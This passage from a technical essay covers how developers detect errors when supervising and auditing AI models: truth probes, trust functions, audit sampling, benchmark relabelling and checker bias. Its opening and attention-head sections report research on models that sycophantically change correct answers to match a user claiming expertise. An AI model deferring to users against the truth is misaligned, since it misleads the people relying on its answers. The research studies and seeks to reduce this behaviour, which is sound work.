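A probe trained on many true answers can still fail when a user's opinion is involved. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. They then collected cases where the model had changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on these cases, barely better than guessing.

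A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the changed answers, did well on every one. So the activations did contain a common signal, but the narrower probes hadn't detected it. Training the model as an assistant seems to be part of the reason they failed. Before that training, probes for ordinary truths in the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.74 on the changed answers, compared with 0.62 afterwards.

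Ying and colleagues call the changed answers "sycophantic lying", but a changed answer doesn't prove that the model still held its first view. The model may have taken the user's doctorate as evidence and changed its view, in which case there would be no lie for a truth probe to detect.

A probe for sycophancy may also learn to detect any agreement if its training examples contrast a model that agrees with a user and one that disagrees. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against this by including cases where the user was right, which make up 29% of its non-sycophantic examples. A probe that has learned only to detect agreement would mislabel these as sycophantic.

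### Reading the supervisor's activations

If the supervisor is also a model, its activations may show when its labels are wrong. *Trust Functions* trains a small network, called a *trust function*, on questions with known answers. The network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations after the supervisor has written an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Developers then apply the network to new questions, keep the labels it rates most likely to be right, and train the student on those.

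The results below compare students trained on equal numbers of examples, with accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Supervisor → student | No training | Random supervisor labels | Trusted labels | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3, 1.7B → 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
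| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B → 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Trusted labels did better than random ones in every row, by 0.6 to 6.2 points. For OLMo2 in chess, the student trained on trusted labels still did far worse than one trained on true answers.

The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted labels than with true answers, mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. The filter favoured easier puzzles, though that alone didn't explain the gain for the largest students. About 5% of the trusted moves were wrong according to the dataset. Replacing them with the official answers lowered the student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%, because some of the "wrong" moves were stronger than the official ones.

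Trust functions have an advantage over methods that look only for consistency, because they can learn from true answers to recognize the supervisor's systematic errors. But those errors have to appear in the questions with known answers. A trust function trained without recursive programs can't learn that the reviewer misjudges them. The known answers can come from a different dataset, but the task should have the same format. For example, performance fell when the researchers moved a trust function from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method also needs the supervisor's activations, which rules out human supervisors.

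### Where a user's opinion enters

Probes can show what information is present in a model's activations but not whether the model uses it. Chen, Ying and colleagues studied this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026) by changing the activations directly. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the suggestion, copied activations from the run without the suggestion into the other run, and checked whether the model then answered correctly.

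In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to affect the answer around layer 12, but the model did not settle on an answer until layer 17. Much of the opinion's effect came from a few *attention heads*, parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another. Switching off a few of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the two other models tested, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread over more heads.

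Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the researchers removed the answer options, put the opinion after the model's first answer, or had the opinion describe an answer without naming it. Only four of the ten were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", and several of the other heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also found influential heads that respond strongly to a user's doubt.

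With the user's opinion present, the heads that normally retrieve the right answer contained the user's wrong answer instead. The model could still retrieve the right answer once the researchers removed the opinion's influence, but these heads, at least, had not retrieved it before then. This complicates the idea that a deferring model has the right answer but gives the user's instead.

Switching off the opinion heads isn't an obvious fix either, because it could also make the model ignore good corrections. Chen and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems.

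### When the probe and the output disagree

Suppose that the student from the earlier example is right on 850 of 1,000 yes/no questions, a probe on its activations is right on 880, and the two disagree on 90. The probe must then be right on 60 of those and the student on 30:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe agrees with the student | 820 | 90 |
| Probe disagrees with the student | 30 | 60 |

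The student is wrong two times in three when the probe disagrees with it, compared with about one time in ten when the probe agrees. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but replacing the student's answers with the probe's would introduce 30 new errors.

These numbers depend on the probe being accurate, which developers can't assume. If the probe has learned Alice's opinion, a mismatch shows only that the student disagrees with Alice. Even an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model "knew" the right answer, because the probe may combine information in a way that the model never does. Ying and colleagues found a direction in one model's activations that predicted truth across all their tests, yet pushing the activations in that direction made the model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Evidence that the model can do better is stronger when changing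 its activations brings back the right answer, as in the attention-head study.

The probe also misses 90 of the student's 150 errors. On some of those questions, the student's activations may never have encoded the right answer. On others, the probe may have learned to predict the supervisor's label or the student's output instead of the right answer. If developers train the probe on the same supervisor's labels as the student, both can learn the same systematic errors, and the probe will then miss them.

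## Which answers should be checked when only a few can be?

Suppose a student and its supervisor have both answered 100,000 yes/no questions, with the same percentages as in the earlier example. An expert has time to find the true answers to only 200 of them. The best 200 to check depend on what the developers want to know.

To find out whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the expert should check only questions on which they disagree, because matching answers don't affect the difference. If D is again the disagreement rate and p is the share of disagreements on which the student is right, then

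student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = Dp − D(1 − p) = D(2p − 1)

With D = 10% and p = 75%, the student's gain is 5 percentage points. Developers already know D, so the expert only has to estimate p. With n randomly chosen disagreements, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

2D√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 checks, the standard error is about 0.6 points. If the expert instead drew 200 questions from all 100,000, only about 20 would be disagreements, and the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Reaching 0.6 points that way would take about 2,600 checks.

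When there are more than two possible answers, the student and the supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then D times the difference between the share of disagreements the student gets right and the share the supervisor gets right.

### Copied errors are among the agreements

When a student copies an error, it agrees with its supervisor, so an expert who checks only disagreements will never see it. In the example, about 14% of the agreed answers are wrong. The disagreements would look the same if that share were 0% or 50%:

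| Agreed answers that are wrong | Student's gain | Student's accuracy | Error imitation rate | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 97.5% | 0% | −7.5 points |
| 8.3% | 5 points | 90% | 50% | 0 points |
| 13.9% | 5 points | 85% | 62.5% | 5 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 52.5% | 85.7% | 37.5 points |

To find out whether the student sides more with its supervisor or with the truth, the expert must also check a sample of the answers on which the student and supervisor agree. The student sides more with its supervisor if more than 8.3% of these answers are wrong. With 200 of them checked, an estimate of 13.9% wrong has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points, just small enough to rule out 8.3%.

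The two goals therefore compete for the expert's time. With 400 checks, the standard errors are:

| Checks | Student's gain over supervisor | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 disagreements | 0.4 points | Unknown |
| 200 disagreements, 200 agreements | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 disagreements, 350 agreements | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

The split in the last row is close to the best one for measuring the gap between agreement and accuracy. It follows the general rule of checking more answers from groups that are large or whose results vary a lot.

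Developers can also group answers by the model's stated confidence and check some from each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, the typical error was 2.5 points, only slightly better than the about 2.8 points expected from ordinary random sampling. Dividing the checks equally among the groups raised the error to 4.6 points because too many checks went to small groups.

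Experts should check some answers the model is confident about as well as those it is unsure about, because models can be confidently wrong. Choi and colleagues studied eight models, and on a test with images all eight were overconfident on average, one by 60 percentage points. Grouping answers by confidence still works when a model is overconfident, as long as the expert checks a random sample from every group and weights the results by group size.

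### What new labels revealed about ImageNet

Researchers have sometimes relabelled a well-known test more carefully. The old labels then serve as the supervisor's answers, and the new ones are closer to the truth. The most studied case is ImageNet, whose 50,000 test photos each have one of 1,000 labels. Models usually train on other photos labelled in the same way.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had five people judge each plausible label for a photo, and accepted more than one label where several objects were visible. By this standard, the original labels were right for 90.0% of the photos, and the two best models were right for 90.5%, slightly more than the labels used to train them.

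But the models had also learned the labellers' habits. Photos labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so either of those labels would be correct too. A model that picked a correct label at random would match the original label on about 30% of these photos. Two leading models matched it on 71%. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 extra points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from predicting the labellers better.

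Beyer and colleagues rechecked only the photos where at least one of six models disagreed with the original label, about half of all the photos. They would have missed any labelling error that all six models had learned.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, illustrate how many errors such a filter can miss. They used a model's predictions to flag the 11% of ImageNet photos with the most doubtful labels. Experts found errors in 41% of a sample of flagged photos and in 16% of a sample of unflagged ones. Because the unflagged photos made up 89% of the test set, they contained about three quarters of the errors. Including them raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%, although that figure counts photos that deserved two labels as errors.

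Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole test, but almost reversed it on the 1,428 photos with a clear correction. On those photos, NASNet-Large fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the labellers' systematic errors more closely. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because ResNet-50 both flagged the photos and proposed the corrections, which gave an advantage to ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design.

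*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a newer relabelling, found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet-style labels but by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. We would expect this if the first group had learned the old labels' quirks and had been marked correct for reproducing them.

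Rechecking only a model's apparent mistakes would exaggerate its accuracy. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), corrected labels turned 26% of one model's errors into right answers but also turned 13% of its right answers into errors, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Rechecking only the apparent errors would have raised its measured accuracy to about 74%.

### When models dispute the answer key, who is wrong?

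Several teams rechecked language tests in 2026. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "week" means any seven days or a period starting on Sunday. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity questions, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) covers seven preference and multiple-choice tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions.

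| Test | Items rechecked | Items with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 363 whose label at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed | 58% |
| Cybersecurity | About 1,000 where at least half of the models gave the same other answer | 24% |
| Seven preference and multiple-choice tests | The 200 most suspicious, judging by 114 models' answers | 95% |
| Physics questions | All 99 that the researchers reviewed closely | 16% |

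The first three rates describe only the suspicious items, so they can't be used as error rates for whole tests. They also differ greatly. In cybersecurity, the answer key was right in 65% of the disputes, so the models usually shared an error. An answer is therefore worth rechecking when most models disagree with the key, but their disagreement alone is a poor reason to change it.

In the word-meaning study, three lexicographers reviewed each disputed item separately, and two had to agree before a label could change. They corrected 211 labels, kept 96 and removed 56 items that had no agreed answer. Philippov and colleagues point out that every correction moved a label towards a meaning that at least one leading model had chosen, because nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items. The corrected test may therefore favour such models slightly.

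Humanity's Last Exam needed far more repair. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of its questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On items where the revision changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. That moved GPT-5.2 from third place to first among the models tested on those items, but the ranking on the whole test stayed the same. Some of the rise may come from clearer questions rather than corrected answers.

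Very hard tests are especially likely to have errors in their answer keys. If test makers keep the questions that models fail, they also keep questions with a wrong key, because a model that answers those correctly gets marked wrong.

### Combining a few true answers with many imperfect ones

Developers can learn more from a few expert checks by combining them with cheap but imperfect verdicts, such as an AI judge's. Suppose the judge marks all 100,000 of the student's answers and accepts 90% of them. Experts then check a random 200 and find that the judge wrongly accepted 12 and wrongly rejected 2. It therefore counted 10 too many as right, which is 5% of the sample. Subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 85% for the student's accuracy.

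This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (true result − judge's verdict) over the checked answers

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. This holds only if the answers to check are chosen at random and the checks are correct. In the example, 200 checks give a standard error of 1.8 points with the judge, compared with 2.5 without it. Reaching 1.8 points without the judge would take about 180 more checks.

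The supervisor's labels could also serve as the judge, accepting every answer that matches them. They would accept 90% of the answers, and the correction would average −5 points, the gap between agreement and accuracy with its sign reversed. But the standard error would be 3.1 points, larger than with no judge. The student is right on 86% of the answers that match the supervisor's and on 75% of the others, so a match is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Newer versions of the method can give a poor judge less weight, but even with the best weight, these labels would reduce the number of checks needed by less than 1%.

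Choi and colleagues studied another correction, in which people's checks serve only to measure how the judge behaves. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers, a share f of wrong answers and a share q of all answers, then

accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 86.75% of all answers, the student's implied accuracy is 85%. The closer the first two rates are, the more any sampling error distorts this estimate. A judge that accepts nearly everything is therefore almost useless for estimating the student's accuracy, even though the judge can look accurate when the student is usually right.

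The researchers had eight models judge one another's answers to text questions, which gave 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human checks needed in only 6 of those pairs, and in none of the 56 pairs on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human checks as having people check the answers directly. Prediction-powered inference carries less risk, because developers can reduce the judge's weight to zero and still use the human checks.

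Developers can also use a few true answers to choose which supervisor a student should learn from, which they could not do with unlabelled data in the earlier example of two worlds. For linear students, *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the number of true answers needed depends on how many supervisors developers want to compare, not on the size of the student.

### When the checkers make mistakes

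So far, the experts have always been right. The following table shows what an audit of the same student would report with less reliable checkers:

| | Correct checks | Checkers wrong at random on 10% | Checkers who share all the supervisor's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements the student wins | 75% | 70% | 0% |
| Student's gain over supervisor | 5 points | 4 points | −10 points |
| Agreed answers found wrong | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
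| Agreement minus accuracy | 5 points | 12 points | 0 points |

Checkers' random mistakes shrink the student's measured gain but don't change its direction. They distort the results more among the answers where the student and supervisor agree, because most of those answers are right and can be wrongly rejected. Even if the student had copied no errors, these checkers would mark 10% of the agreed answers as wrong, and the student would appear to have copied errors from the supervisor. Checking every rejected agreement a second time would remove most of these false alarms. Checkers who share the supervisor's beliefs are worse, because they hide every copied error and count every correction against the student.

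Choi and colleagues show that developers who know how often checkers accept right and wrong answers can correct for the checkers' errors with the same formula as for an AI judge. They can estimate those rates from answers that a more reliable panel has settled. If they have only one unreliable verdict per answer and don't know the checkers' error rates, they generally can't work out the student's accuracy, even with a larger audit.

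The remedy for checkers' mistakes depends on their cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a difficult item, by a person's lasting tendencies and by passing distraction. Asking the same person again can expose a distracted mistake, while asking someone else can expose a personal bias or a gap in knowledge. But if the item misleads people, a larger panel may only repeat the mistake.

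### When checkers see the model's answer first

Checking is faster when people see the model's answer and only have to approve or correct it, but seeing the answer also makes them more likely to approve errors. For example, checkers might approve the student's answer without thinking on 20% of questions and judge the rest correctly. If the student wins half of the disagreements, it will then appear to win 60%, and the audit will report a false gain of 2 points. The checkers will also miss a fifth of the copied errors.

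Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this kind of checking with 2,784 people, who reviewed emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When people had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw the AI's figures, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

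When several checkers have seen the same suggestion, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Beck and colleagues note that such checkers may agree because the suggestion influenced all of them.

It is safer for checkers to answer the question before they see any other answer. If that takes too long, they can compare the student's and supervisor's answers in random order, without knowing whose is whose. Philippov and colleagues hid the sources this way, but their software highlighted the meanings that earlier annotators or models had found plausible. They acknowledge that this may have influenced the lexicographers.

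Even the list of choices given to checkers affects their answers. In the ImageNet study, ordinary workers and experts saw the original label and one alternative. The workers chose the alternative for 25% of the flagged photos and the experts for 18%. Experts more often said that neither label fitted.

Checkers should also not be able to guess which answers are under suspicion. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two AI judges, had people recheck every item where at least one judge disagreed with the label, mixed with a sample where both agreed with it, without showing them the labels. The sample also shows how often the labels are wrong when both judges agree with them.

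### Where better answers come from

Sometimes developers can wait for the outcome, as in the study of credit-card complaints, which scored its models on what the companies eventually decided. But outcomes may take years and often exist only for some cases. A bank that rejects a loan application, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

A physical test can settle a question without relying on anyone's opinion. Somebody can open the vault and look for the diamond, or run a program that the reviewer rejected for using recursion. But a test covers only the cases somebody tries, so the two faulty programs in the earlier table of ten would pass every test that didn't include an empty input.

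A formal proof can cover every possible input. Software checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. But the proof establishes only the statement as written, so people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. For example, a proof that a program sorts every non-empty list can be correct even if the program fails on an empty one.

Many questions allow none of these, which leaves expert panels. Panels are slow, and their members don't always agree. The ImageNet experts spent about 67 seconds on each photo, compared with 5 for ordinary workers, and still disagreed at first on 23% of the photos. The three lexicographers all chose the same meaning for only 124 of the 363 disputed words.

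How many answers a panel can settle also depends on the field. Among the questions from Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first round of checks, Zhai and colleagues' reviewers could judge whether the official answer was right for 96% of the mathematics questions, but they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. If an audit drops the uncertain questions, its results apply only to the ones experts could settle, and the student may have copied more errors on the rest.
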